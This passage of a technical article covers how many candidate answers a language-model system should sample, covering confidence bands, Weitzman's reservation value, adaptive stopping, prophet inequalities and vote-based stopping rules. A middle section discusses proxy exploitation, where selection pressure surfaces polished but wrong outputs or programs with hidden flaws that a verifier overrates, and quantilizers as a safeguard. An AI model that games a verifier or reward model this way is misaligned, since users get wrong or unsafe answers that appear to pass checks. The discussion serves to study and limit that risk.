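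Sampling error is a further problem. A designer who measures accuracy at 64 values of N and picks the N with the highest result will probably pick one whose result was partly luck. The same selection effect inflates the winner's score in best-of-N. To guard against it, the designer needs a simultaneous confidence band, a set of intervals that together contain the true accuracy at every N with, say, 95% probability.

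Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) showed in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* that such a band requires far more generated answers than the curve itself. They used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. Generating 64 answers per question, or 6,400 in all, gives an unbiased estimate at every N from 1 to 64. A standard design with a fixed sample size needs 192,000 answers to certify all 64 points to within 1/32, or about 3.1 percentage points. Their method needed 79,133, at a cost of $1.91.

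Their saving comes from separating the variation between questions from the variation within each question. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time on half the questions and 98% of the time on the other half. The result on a randomly chosen question has a variance of 0.25, but repeated results on the same question have a variance of only 0.02. An audit that tests every question equally often can ignore the differences between questions if it can measure the smaller variance. Sarkar and Baichoo measure it with two independent runs on each question. If A and B are the two results, each 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, then on a question with success rate *p*, (A − B)² averages 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single result. The audit repeats these paired runs and stops generating long runs once the intervals for large N are narrow enough.

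Even this certified curve doesn't identify the best N precisely. A band of ±3.1 points guarantees only that the N with the highest lower limit is within 6.2 points of the best. On these questions, with the model's own confidence as the verifier, going from one candidate to 64 raised accuracy only from 73.6% to 76.7%, so the band is generally too wide to show that extra candidates help. Halving its width would take roughly 200,000 answers, according to the formula Sarkar and Baichoo fitted.

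Labelling answers could cost more than generating them. The audit needed 6,160 correctness labels, but multiple-choice answers repeat so often that only 256 distinct answers needed grading. Essays and long programs rarely repeat, so an expert might have to judge thousands of them.

The band also covers only the 100 listed questions. To extend it to new questions of the same kind, Sarkar and Baichoo widen it by √(ln(2K/α)/(2*m*)), where K is the number of budgets, *m* the number of questions, and α the extra chance of error. With 64 budgets, 100 questions and α = 5%, the band widens by 20 points on each side. Reducing this to 3.1 points would take about 4,000 questions.

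Choosing N requires less certainty about the whole curve than this, because the choice depends only on differences between budgets. Nearby budgets usually return the same answer. If no scores tie, the best of the first 60 candidates is also the best of all 64 with probability 60/64, or 94%. Comparing budgets on the same questions therefore cancels much of the error, as it did for SPLIT.

A slightly wrong N may also reduce accuracy only a little. Sarkar and Baichoo examined 185 sets of stored answers to benchmark questions, each scored by a reward model or another verifier. In the median set, accuracy came within 3.1 points of its best value by ten candidates. In a larger group of 217 sets, accuracy with 64 candidates was at most 3.1 points below the best accuracy with fewer candidates. On benchmarks like these, a moderate fixed budget is unlikely to put average accuracy far below its best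 value.

A flat average can still hide large differences between queries. Suppose that going from one candidate to 64 raises accuracy from 40% to 80% on half the queries and lowers it from 80% to 40% on the rest. The average is 60% at both budgets, so a designer looking only at the average would choose one candidate to save compute. A system that chose the better budget for each query would reach 80%.

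## Stop when a candidate's score is high enough

A system can adapt its budget to each query without labels by checking scores as they come in. When an early candidate scores very well, further candidates are unlikely to beat it, so the system can stop. This requires a score threshold, and in the 1970s economists solved a version of the problem of how to set one.

### The reservation value

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), Martin Weitzman considered a searcher who faces a set of closed boxes. Each box holds a prize, and the searcher knows the distribution of the prize and the cost of opening the box. The searcher can open boxes in any order, stop at any time, and keep the best prize found. Researchers call this the Pandora's box problem. Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value *r*, defined by

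E[max(*v* − *r*, 0)] = *c*,

where *v* is the prize and *c* is the cost. A searcher who already holds a prize worth *r* would gain nothing, on average, from opening the box. The best strategy opens boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stops when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation value of every box that is still closed.

Kalayci and colleagues treat each candidate as a box whose prize is its proxy score. One model generates all the candidates, so the boxes are identical and the rule simplifies to drawing candidates until a score reaches *r*, then returning that candidate.

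To see why this is optimal, let *m* be the best score so far. One more candidate raises it by E[max(*v* − *m*, 0)] on average, which is more than *c* if *m* is below *r* and less than *c* if *m* is above it. So another draw is worth its cost while *m* is below *r*. Once *m* is above *r*, no further draw is, because *m* never falls. The number of candidates already drawn doesn't matter, because the money spent on them can't be recovered.

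The strategy's expected net value is exactly *r*. If a share *s* of candidates score above *r*, the search costs *c*/*s* on average. The accepted score also exceeds *r* by *c*/*s* on average, so the two cancel.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each candidate subtracts 0.005 from the net value. Then E[max(*v* − *r*, 0)] is (1 − *r*)²/2, which equals 0.005 when *r* is 0.9. One candidate in ten scores above 0.9, so the search takes ten draws on average. The accepted score averages 0.95, and subtracting 0.05 for the draws leaves a net value of 0.9. The best fixed budget is 13 candidates, with a net value of 0.864.

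This example is more general than it looks. If a system replaces each score by its rank among all possible candidates for the query, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores were, as long as ties are rare. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, use this to calculate the most that stopping can save. Best-of-N returns an average rank of N/(N + 1), and the optimal stopping rule reaches the same average with a fraction 1/2 − 1/(2N) fewer candidates. Best-of-19, for example, matches the average rank of 0.95 above but needs 19 draws instead of ten. The saving can approach half but never reach it. (How close a stopping rule can get to the best of all N candidates is a separate question, which prophet inequalities address.)

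### When the score distribution is unknown

The system doesn't know the distribution of scores for a new query, so it cannot calculate *r* in advance. Kalayci and colleagues estimate it while sampling. After each candidate, their algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on *r*, a value that *r* is unlikely to exceed given the scores so far, and stops once the best score passes that bound. The bound is high when there are few scores, which protects against stopping too early, and tightens as more arrive.

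The mathematics is simplest when scores are exponentially distributed with mean μ, because then *r* = μ ln(μ/*c*) and a bound on the mean gives a bound on *r*. For this case they prove that, as long as the confidence bounds hold, the loss from not knowing the distribution is of order μ, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

Reward models raise another problem, because their typical scores differ greatly between prompts. A score of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for another, so a single cost in score units would make little sense. Kalayci and colleagues therefore compare each score *v* with κ, an estimate of the 99th percentile of scores for the same prompt, and convert it to an acceptance rate:

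min(1, 2e^*v* / (e^*v* + e^κ)).

A candidate that scores at or above the benchmark has an acceptance rate of 100%. The rate is 54% for a candidate one unit below the benchmark and 24% for a candidate two units below. The algorithm estimates κ from a handful of scores by exponentiating them and fitting an exponential distribution to those above the median.

The experiments used 200 prompts, four small language models and two reward models, and drew candidates from 960 stored responses for each combination. For targets of 0.75 and above, the adaptive method reached the same average acceptance rate as best-of-N with 15 to 35% fewer candidates, and the savings were largest for the strictest targets. When both methods used the same average number of candidates, the adaptive method found the higher score in a little over 54% of comparisons for most cost settings, counting each tie as half a win.

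### Including the cost of waiting

These savings count only candidates. A server can often generate 40 candidates at once, whereas a rule that examines each score before drawing again could take up to 40 times as long. Jacobson and colleagues therefore allow only two batches. The system draws the first, notes the best score and the time taken, and decides whether to draw a second batch and how large to make it. If the best candidate so far has rank *u*, a second batch of N candidates raises that rank on average by

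N/(N + 1) − *u* + *u*^(N + 1)/(N + 1).

For a batch of ten, the expected gain is 0.117 when *u* is 0.8 but only 0.011 when *u* is 0.95. The system draws a second batch if the gain exceeds the combined penalty for generating the candidates and for the predicted wait. A slow first batch suggests that the server is busy and the second batch will also be slow, so the system stops at a lower rank.

Jacobson and colleagues simulated this policy with stored scores from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. They compared it with best-of-40 at the same average rank, and with a version given only the average waiting time. A batch of 80 took five seconds on average.

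| Value of one second, in candidates | Share of waiting time that grows with batch size | Saving with average wait | Saving with measured wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 10 | None | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | Half | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| 10 | All | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| 100 | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 | Half | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| 100 | All | 9.9% | 28.2% |

*Reduction in the combined cost of candidates and waiting, relative to best-of-40.*

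The first row shows how much of the theoretical saving remains when waiting carries no penalty. A rule that knew the score distribution and drew candidates one at a time would save 48.75%. Limiting it to two batches reduces the saving to 25.0%, and having to estimate the ranks reduces it to 10.1%. Jacobson and colleagues expect real servers to resemble the rows marked "half", where the saving is 2.6%. Even that may be too high, because the waiting times were simulated and the first batch's speed perfectly predicted the second's.

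### What stopping does to proxy exploitation

Both teams measured quality by the reward model's scores, so their results show that stopping finds high-scoring candidates with little computation, but not that those candidates are good. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the reward model's biases and does nothing to reduce them.

Stopping early can still select a candidate with an extreme score, where verifiers fail. With the threshold at rank 0.9, the first candidate above it is equally likely to come from anywhere in the top tenth, so it has a 0.10 probability of being in the top 1%.

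| | Stop at rank 0.9 | Best-of-10 | Best-of-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of draws | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Average rank of the answer | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Answer ranks below 0.9 | 0% | 35% | 14% |
| Answer ranks from 0.9 to 0.99 | 90% | 56% | 69% |
| Answer ranks in the top 1% | 10% | 9.6% | 17% |

Stopping nearly halves the exposure to the top 1% compared with best-of-19, which returns the same average rank, but doesn't reduce it compared with best-of-10, which uses the same compute. In general, stopping never reduces this exposure at equal compute. A rule that uses N draws on average accepts the top 1/N of candidates, so its answer falls in the top fraction δ with probability Nδ, provided δ is no larger than 1/N. For best-of-N the probability is 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is never higher. The advantage of stopping at equal compute is that it avoids low-ranking answers.

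Lower compute costs increase the exposure. If the payoff is a candidate's rank, the threshold, or reservation value, is 1 − √(2*c*), where *c* is the cost per candidate. If *c* falls from 0.005 to 0.00005, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and every answer the system returns comes from the top 1%. Best-of-100 uses the same average compute and returns an answer from the top 1% 63% of the time.

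Taylor (2016) had already proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to an AI agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution over actions, ranked by score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a closed-form definition: an action *x* above the cutoff has probability P(*x*)/*q*, where P is the base distribution, and tied actions at the cutoff share the remaining probability. Stopping at the first candidate above rank 0.9 is therefore a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 and the language model as its base distribution.

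The formula also guarantees that, however bad the verifier is, no kind of answer can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as in a single random draw. If 1% of the model's programs contain a hidden security flaw and *q* is 10%, at most 10% of the returned programs will contain it, even if the verifier gives flawed programs higher scores. Best-of-N can make any kind of answer at most N times as likely, because it takes N draws. At equal compute, the two worst-case limits are the same.

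*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random apple is very likely safe, but searching hard for an extreme one could turn up only bad apples. The paper also raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. Here the base distribution is the language model, and if 10% of its programs are flawed, the top-scoring tenth could all be flawed.

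*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open how a quantilizing agent could set its own threshold. The reservation value can set it, but this makes *q* depend on the price of compute, whereas the safe value of *q* depends on how reliable the verifier is. A designer who wants the quantilizer's protection would need a minimum *q* that doesn't fall as compute gets cheaper.

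*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that limiting optimisation in this way restricts an agent's abilities generally, and questions whether the added safety is worth the lost performance. The objection is weaker when choosing among finished answers, because picking at random from the top-scoring tenth lowers performance only if true quality keeps rising with score within that tenth. If quality falls as score rises there, the restriction improves the answer.

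### Accept/reject sampling compared with best-of-N

Dorner and colleagues compare how often the two methods give correct answers. They set the threshold for accept/reject sampling so that it uses N draws on average, and prove that this method is at least as accurate as best-of-N if the verifier's ROC curve is concave. For example, with a perfect verifier and 40% of candidates correct, sampling until the verifier accepts one takes 2.5 draws on average and always succeeds, while best-of-3 succeeds 78% of the time. Best-of-N wastes draws on queries where the first candidate is correct, and on others it stops before finding a correct one.

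An ROC curve is concave if a higher score is always at least as good evidence of a correct answer as a lower one, which means the quality curve never slopes down. Dorner and colleagues also prove that, under this condition, best-of-N accuracy cannot fall as N grows. Their theorem therefore supports stopping at a high enough score only where proxy exploitation cannot happen.

If the curve is not concave, the order can reverse. For example, in the earlier query, 20% of programs are correct, but the top-scoring 1% look polished but are incorrect.

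| Average number of draws | Stop at a threshold | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 64% |
| 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 20 | 80% | 81% |
| 50 | 50% | 60% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% |

*Chance that the returned program is correct.*

Stopping at a threshold does far better than best-of-N when the budget is small, because it rejects the ordinary failures. As the budget grows, the threshold rises until only polished failures pass, while best-of-N still returns a correct program whenever none of its candidates is a polished failure.

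Experiments so far come from the favourable part of this range. Dorner and colleagues (ICLR 2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer the questions in MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with two larger Qwen3 models as verifiers. They capped accept/reject sampling at 25 draws and counted a query with no accepted answer as wrong. Accept/reject sampling was more accurate than best-of-N at the same average number of draws, and the gap closed as that number grew.

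Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, found that stopping at a score threshold saved a lot of compute. The verifier is a second model that reads a candidate's final answer and rates how likely the candidate's reasoning would be given that answer. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, stopping at the first candidate to score above the threshold gave a correct answer 96.2% of the time with about four draws, compared with 96.9% for choosing the best of all 32. On GSM8K, the figures were 75.2% and 76.5%. Both tests included only problems with at least one correct and one wrong answer among the 32. Accuracy was still rising slowly at 32 draws, so there was no sign that drawing more candidates exploited the verifier's errors. The experiment therefore supports stopping early to save compute.

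A designer can check in advance whether accept/reject sampling is likely to help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) used a single round of verdicts to predict how much this sampling would raise accuracy, then ran it with up to ten attempts per problem, pairing each of 12 models as solver with each of the 12 as verifier. The predictions tracked the actual gains more closely with ten attempts than with three.

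A verifier that decides when to stop also needs a different balance of errors from one that only ranks a finished set of candidates, because a wrong acceptance ends the search. The olympiad mathematics system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) therefore stops only when two models each judge a proof correct eight times out of eight. In an audit, adding eight judgments from a third, more lenient model removed only two of the 25 accepted proofs, and both were correct.

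Even a strict threshold becomes less reliable after a long search. Weitzman's rule doesn't depend on the number of past draws because it assumes a known distribution. When the share of correct candidates is unknown, a long run of rejections suggests that the share is small. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If one candidate in five passes, 8% of the accepted answers are wrong, but if only one in forty passes, 80% are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this relationship for mathematics problems, and human experts who rechecked accepted answers confirmed that false accepts were more common when more attempts were needed.

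### Stopping on expected true quality

Weitzman's argument works for any payoff the searcher can calculate after opening a box, so the payoff can be a candidate's expected true quality given its score, rather than the score itself. The reservation value is then in units of true quality, and the system stops at the first candidate whose expected quality reaches it.

Skufca and ben-Avraham (2018), in *Sampling with Costs*, work this out for normally distributed quality and error, with examples from hiring and choosing a mate. If quality has standard deviation *a* and the error has standard deviation *b*, a candidate that scores *w* above average has an expected quality *wa*²/(*a*² + *b*²) above average. When *a* = *b*, half of any apparent advantage is, on average, error. The expected true gain from one more candidate shrinks in the same proportion, so the search should end sooner.

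Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and generating each candidate subtracts 0.05 from the net value. A system that treats scores as true values stops at a score of 2.0, after 13 draws on average, for a true net value of 0.68. The corrected rule stops at 1.5, after seven draws on average, for a net value of 0.77. A noisier verifier therefore justifies fewer candidates, even when higher scores are always better.

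When the highest scores are evidence of a wrong answer, the correction does more than lower the threshold. The two rules behave very differently for the earlier verifier, whose Gaussian errors were twice as spread out on wrong answers as on right ones, at a cost of 0.01 per candidate.

| | Scores at face value | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts scores | above 3.9 | from 0.6 to 2.0 |
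| Average number of draws | 73 | 3 |
| Answer is right | 7% | 69% |

The system now accepts only scores within a band, rejecting suspiciously high scores as well as low ones. In the polished-failure example, the band would run from rank 0.79 to 0.99, and the system would always return a correct program, after five draws on average.

This repair loses the main advantage of stopping rules, which is that they need no labels. Estimating expected quality requires labelled candidates, just as calibrating a budget does. Labels matter most in the top 1%, but only about ten of every 1,000 labelled candidates come from there. An average over past queries can also put the upper edge of the band in the wrong place for a new query.

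The system must also estimate where a new candidate ranks, which is hard to do from only a few scores. Jacobson and colleagues estimated the true rank of the best candidate in a batch from the batch's scores, correcting for bias with data from other prompts. The typical error was 5.3 percentage points with 15 scores, 1.4 with 60 and 0.5 with 240. Always guessing 15/16, the average rank of the best of 15, would give an error of about 6 points, so the 15 scores add almost no information. They are too few to determine whether the best candidate lies just inside the band or in the suspicious top 1%.

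A band defined by raw scores avoids this estimate, but it works only if a given score means the same thing on every query. The reward models that Kalayci and colleagues tested don't meet that condition. A verifier that gives well-calibrated probabilities of correctness would meet it, but its scores would need no correction.

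## What prophet inequalities guarantee for a stopping rule

Weitzman's searcher pays to open each box and can go back to any box already opened. In the classical prophet problem, a stopper sees values for free but cannot go back to one already rejected. N independent, non-negative values arrive one at a time, and the stopper, who knows their distributions, must accept or reject each one before seeing the next. The stopper is compared with a prophet who sees all N values in advance and takes the largest. A prophet inequality guarantees that the stopper can average at least a fixed fraction of the prophet's average, whatever the distributions are.

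### The one-half guarantee

Krengel and Sucheston (1977) announced the first prophet inequality in *Semiamarts and finite values*. In its sharp form, it guarantees that some stopping rule for independent nonnegative values has an expected payoff of at least half the expected largest value. Samuel-Cahn (1984) showed in *Comparison of Threshold Stop Rules and Maximum for Independent Nonnegative Random Variables* that a single threshold is enough. The stopper sets the threshold at the median of the distribution of the largest value and accepts the first value that reaches it.

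The proof is short if ties are ignored. Let *T* be the threshold and *M* the largest value, so *M* reaches *T* with probability 1/2. The stopper then collects *T* with probability 1/2, plus any excess over *T*. The stopper sees any given value with probability at least 1/2, because with probability 1/2 no value reaches *T* and the stopper sees them all. The expected excess is therefore at least half the sum of E[max(*X* − *T*, 0)] over all the values *X*, and that sum is at least E[max(*M* − *T*, 0)]. The prophet's average is at most *T* + E[max(*M* − *T*, 0)], and the stopper gets at least half of that on average.

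No stopping rule can guarantee more than half of the prophet's expected value. Suppose the first value is always 1, and the second is 100 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. The stopper averages 1 whether it accepts the first value or waits for the second. The prophet, who sees both values in advance, takes the 100 when it appears and the 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.99. Making the second value rarer and proportionally larger brings the prophet's average as close to 2 as desired, while the stopper's stays at 1.

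### Candidates from one model

That example needs two different distributions, but candidates that one model generates for one query all come from the same distribution. The guarantee then rises to about 0.745. Work by Hill and Kertz in the 1980s had shown that no rule could guarantee more, and Correa, Foncea and colleagues (2021), in *Posted Price Mechanisms and Optimal Threshold Strategies for Random Arrivals*, proved that a rule with changing thresholds achieves it. The constant is 1/β, where β ≈ 1.341 solves

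∫ d*y* / (*y*(1 − ln *y*) + β − 1) = 1, taken from 0 to 1.

With thresholds fixed in advance, the best guarantee is 1 − 1/e, or 0.632. A rule that accepts only the top 1/N of values ends with nothing with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e as N grows. When it accepts a value, that value is on average at least as large as the prophet's.

Stopping rules can do much better on most distributions than in the worst case. *The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems* (Demers, 2018) gives the best rule for values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With *m* candidates still to come, the rule accepts any value above A_m, where A_0 = 0 and A_(m+1) = (A_m² + 1)/2. With ten candidates, the threshold falls from 0.85 for the first to 0.5 for the ninth. The rule draws 4.6 candidates on average, and the value it accepts averages 0.861, which is 95% of the prophet's 0.909.

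A system facing a new query doesn't know the distribution of its scores. *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2018) proved that the best guarantee without this knowledge drops to 1/e, or 0.368. The rule that achieves it comes from the secretary problem, in which an employer tries to hire the best of N applicants who arrive in random order. The rule rejects the first 37% of candidates and then accepts the first one that beats all those before it.

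Sample scores from the same distribution raise the guarantee. With N − 1 samples, the stopper can use the largest as the threshold for the first candidate. Each rejected score joins the pool, a random score is then removed, and the largest remaining score becomes the next threshold. This rule guarantees 0.632 of the expected maximum score. *Unknown I.I.D. Prophets* (2020) raised the guarantee with N samples to 0.648.

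| What the stopper knows about the scores | Best guarantee for large N |
|---|---|
| The full distribution | 0.745 |
| On the order of N² samples | As close to 0.745 as desired |
| N samples | Between 0.648 and 0.693 |
| A vanishing fraction of N samples | 0.368 |

For a language model, these samples are hard to get. Scores differ between queries, so a useful sample is another candidate for the same query, which takes as much compute to generate as one the system could return. Records of past queries help less. *Unknown I.I.D. Prophets* shows that 0.368 remains the limit even if the stopper knows which distributions are possible and how likely each one is, although a short list of possibilities might allow more. *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set of Samples* (Wang, 2018) proves that if the values come from different distributions, as when each candidate comes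 from a different model, one sample from each restores the one-half guarantee.

The 0.368 limit depends on extreme distributions. The proof uses a rare top value at least N³ times larger than any other, so the result depends almost entirely on finding it. Stopping rules can do much better when judged by rank. Demers describes a rule that rejects the first √N − 1 candidates and accepts the next one that beats them all. With N = 100, it reaches an average rank of 0.905 for any continuous score distribution, after about 31 draws. Best-of-10 reaches 0.909 with ten draws because it can return an earlier candidate.

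### When the system can keep its candidates

Language-model candidates usually stay in memory, so the stopper can return to an earlier one. *The Role of Commitment in Optimal Stopping* (Correa, Gergatsouli and Ziliotto, 2025) points out that the problem is then trivial if drawing candidates also has no penalty, because the stopper can look at all of them, take the best, and match the prophet. The classical guarantees fit systems that must decide on each candidate before seeing the next. For example, an agent may have to accept or decline a price before the offer expires, and a system that streams an answer to the user cannot take it back after seeing a better one.

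Partial recall improves the worst-case guarantee only modestly, and in some cases not at all. *Lookback Prophet Inequalities* (Benomar, Baudry and Perchet, 2024) lets the stopper return to a rejected value and recover a fraction γ of it. The best guarantee for values in a fixed order is then 1/(2 − γ), so recovering half of a rejected value raises the guarantee only from 0.50 to 0.67. If going back subtracts a fixed amount from the value, or the recoverable value shrinks by a constant factor at each step, the guarantee stays at 0.50. Kim and Perchet (2026) prove in *Learning in Prophet Inequalities with Noisy Observations* that it also stays there when the stopper can choose among the most recent N − 1 values. In the two-value example, enough zeros between the safe value and the gamble would put the safe value out of reach just before the gamble is settled.

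For most language-model systems, then, the cost of drawing candidates matters more than the loss of rejected ones. Once each draw has a cost, no rule can guarantee a fixed share of the prophet's net value, with or without recall. In an example from Correa and colleagues, applied here to 100 candidates, each candidate is worth 100 with probability 1 in 1,000 and otherwise nothing, and each costs 1 to inspect. A stopper who must inspect at least one loses 0.9 on average, and inspecting more adds to the loss. A prophet searches only when reaching a prize costs less than the prize is worth, and gains 3.9 on average.

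The *difference* between the prophet's net score and the optimal stopping rule's is still limited. *Online Pen Testing* (2022) credits Jones with first studying such limits in 1990. For values between 0 and 1 from a single distribution, with the same cost for each draw, the prophet's average advantage is always below 1/e (about 0.37). Kösters (2004), in *Difference prophet inequalities for [0,1]-valued i.i.d. random variables with cost for observations*, credits Harten with a sound proof of this in 1996 and gives the exact limit for any N, which is 0.32 for ten candidates. These are weak guarantees on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap is often far smaller. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores and a cost of 0.005 per draw, the prophet nets 0.91 and the optimal stopping rule nets 0.90.

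The guarantee is more useful when the goal is to minimise the cost of the draws plus the returned candidate's shortfall from a perfect score. Correa and colleagues show that a stopping rule with recall can keep this total within 1.58 times the prophet's, and that no rule can guarantee a smaller factor. They treat the problem as a version of ski rental, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last must decide each day whether to rent or buy skis. Each draw corresponds to a day's rent, and stopping corresponds to buying at a price equal to the current shortfall.

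A simple rule stops once the total penalty for generating candidates reaches the gap between the maximum score and the best score so far. Suppose the maximum is 1 and each candidate adds a penalty of 0.01. If the best of 20 candidates scores 0.8, the penalty and the gap are both 0.20, so the system stops. The sum of the penalty and the gap is never more than twice the prophet's, and randomising the stopping point lowers this bound to 1.58 times on average. Neither version requires the score distribution, but both require a known maximum score, which a verifier that gives probabilities has and most reward models lack.

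### A share of the score is not a share of the quality

Prophet inequalities apply to the values the stopper sees. If those values are proxy scores, the prophet who takes the highest of N is best-of-N. A rule that guarantees 75% of best-of-N's score may not be useful, because quality can fall at the highest proxy scores.

Suppose half of a model's candidates are plainly wrong and score 1, 40% are correct and score 8, and 10% are wrong but polished and score 10. The system can draw up to ten candidates, cannot go back to one it has rejected, and must accept the tenth if it gets that far.

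| Rule | Average score | Share of prophet's score | Answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet (best-of-10) | 9.30 | 100% | 35% |
| Stopping rule with the highest expected score | 8.92 | 96% | 46% |
| Accept the first score of 8 or more | 8.39 | 90% | 80% |
| Hold out for a 10 | 7.95 | 85% | 15% |

The prophet is right less often than two of the stopping rules because at least one of its ten candidates is a polished failure 65% of the time. The last two rules achieve similar shares of the prophet's score, but one is right about five times as often as the other. A guaranteed share of the highest proxy score therefore gives no useful upper or lower bound on true quality.

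*A Statistical Version of Prophet Inequalities* (Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn, 2001) shows that the earlier correction to the reservation value also restores this guarantee. The correction replaces each score with W, the expected true value of a candidate with that score. A decision to stop can depend only on the scores seen so far, so if the candidates are independent, the returned candidate's true value equals its W on average. Every prophet inequality that holds for observed values, including those with a cost per draw, then holds for true values too. In the example, W is 1 for a score of 8 and 0 for a score of 1 or 10. A stopper who waits for an 8 returns a correct answer 99.4% of the time, and so does a prophet who uses W.

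The repair again requires labels. The candidates must also be independent given the information available to the stopping rule. If some queries produce many convincing but wrong candidates and others produce none, each score is evidence about the type of query, and therefore about the other candidates. Averaging the relationship between score and correctness over past queries doesn't make the candidates independent.

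### Noisy values and unreliable advice

The prophet in the repaired guarantee sees only scores, as the stopper does. The guarantee can vanish against a prophet who sees true quality. Assaf and colleagues consider a verifier that gives random verdicts. If each candidate is correct with a small probability *p*, the stopper succeeds with probability *p*, while the prophet succeeds with probability close to N*p*, up to N times as often.

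Selection can fail even when the verifier is informative. Kim and Perchet model each of N candidates as correct with probability *c*/N, for some constant *c*, and score it by adding Gaussian noise to its true value of 0 or 1. As N grows, the chance that at least one candidate is correct (coverage) approaches 1 − e^(−*c*), or 63% when *c* is 1, but the chance of picking a correct one falls to zero. Their proof covers any choice based on the scores, including one made after seeing all of them, so being able to return to earlier candidates doesn't help.

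Kim and Perchet recover the 0.632 guarantee by assuming that each candidate has observable features and that its true value is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The stopper first estimates the weights from noisy scores, using a fraction of the sequence that shrinks as N grows. It then subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each later candidate's predicted value and accepts the first candidate whose reduced value is in the top 1/N. The guarantee also requires that the average best value not shrink too fast as N grows. In simulations with 100,000 candidates and two features, the method beat both 0.632 and the secretary rule, and its lead over the secretary rule widened as the noise increased.

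This model assumes noise that averages to zero for every kind of candidate, but verifier errors often do not. If a reward model consistently overrates confident prose, the estimated weights will favor it too, and more scores will only make that biased estimate more precise. The margin does not correct this bias because it only protects against having too few scores.

Advice can be unreliable in a different way when it is a verdict and not a number. Moustakides, Liu and Milenkovic (2021), in *Optimal Stopping Methodology for the Secretary Problem with Random Queries*, give the employer a limited number of questions to an expert, who says whether the current applicant is the best of all N. With a perfect expert, the employer hires whenever the answer is yes. With a fallible one, this is no longer optimal. Suppose the expert says "best" with probability *h* about the best applicant and *g* about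 any other. If applicant number *k* is the best so far and the expert says "best", the probability that this is true is

*hk* / (*hk* + *g*(N − *k*)).

This is the precision formula with *k*/N in place of the share of correct candidates. Take 100 applicants, *h* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.2. If the fifth applicant is the best so far and the expert says "best", the chance that this applicant is the best of all 100 is 19%. Passing over the applicant and following the ordinary secretary rule, without the expert, would succeed 32% of the time, so the employer should carry on. If the 95th applicant is the best so far and the expert says "not the best", there is a 70% chance that the expert is wrong, so the employer should hire. The right response to a verdict therefore depends on how far the search has gone, as well as on both of the expert's error rates.

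## Stop when enough candidates agree

The stopping rules described so far need a verifier to score each candidate. If every candidate ends in a definite answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, a system can count matching answers instead and stop once one answer is far enough ahead. In the 1940s, statisticians worked out how large a lead is enough when choosing between two possibilities.

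### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives a rule for choosing between two hypotheses while collecting observations one at a time. For each observation, the observer divides its probability under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. The observer accepts the first hypothesis when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), accepts the second when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise collects another observation. The tolerated error probabilities are α for accepting the first hypothesis when the second is true, and β for accepting the second when the first is true.

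Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. This result assumes that one of the hypotheses is exactly right.

In the seating problem, suppose the model answers 96 with probability 0.5, 72 with probability 0.3, and something else the rest of the time. The system is given the probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, but not which answer has which. Each vote for 96 adds ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51, to the total, each vote for 72 subtracts 0.51, and other answers change nothing. With a 5% error rate on each side, the boundary is ln 19, or 2.94. Since 2.94/0.51 is 5.8, the system stops when one answer leads by six votes. It then picks the more common answer 95.5% of the time, after 27 candidates on average. A vote with a fixed number of candidates would need about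 55 to do as well.

Under this rule, 6–0 and 60–54 are equally strong evidence because the gap between the two probabilities is known in advance. If the gap is unknown, 60–54 should count as a near tie. Rules for language models therefore usually require a larger lead as the runner-up gets more votes.

### Rules for language-model votes

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced adaptive-consistency, a stopping rule that uses only the vote counts of the two most frequent answers, v₁ for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up. The rule starts by treating every split between the two answers as equally likely, so after the votes, the leader's share *q* has a density proportional to *q*^v₁ (1 − *q*)^v₂. Sampling stops when the probability that *q* exceeds one half is at least 95%.

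That 95% is not a guarantee. The system checks after every vote, and each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. If two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the less common one wins the first four votes 4% of the time, and four straight votes are enough to stop. *ConSol* (2025) uses Wald's test on votes to control the errors that repeated checking causes. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, describe another rule, PPR-1v1, which keeps the probability of stopping on the wrong leader below δ. With K possible answers, it stops when

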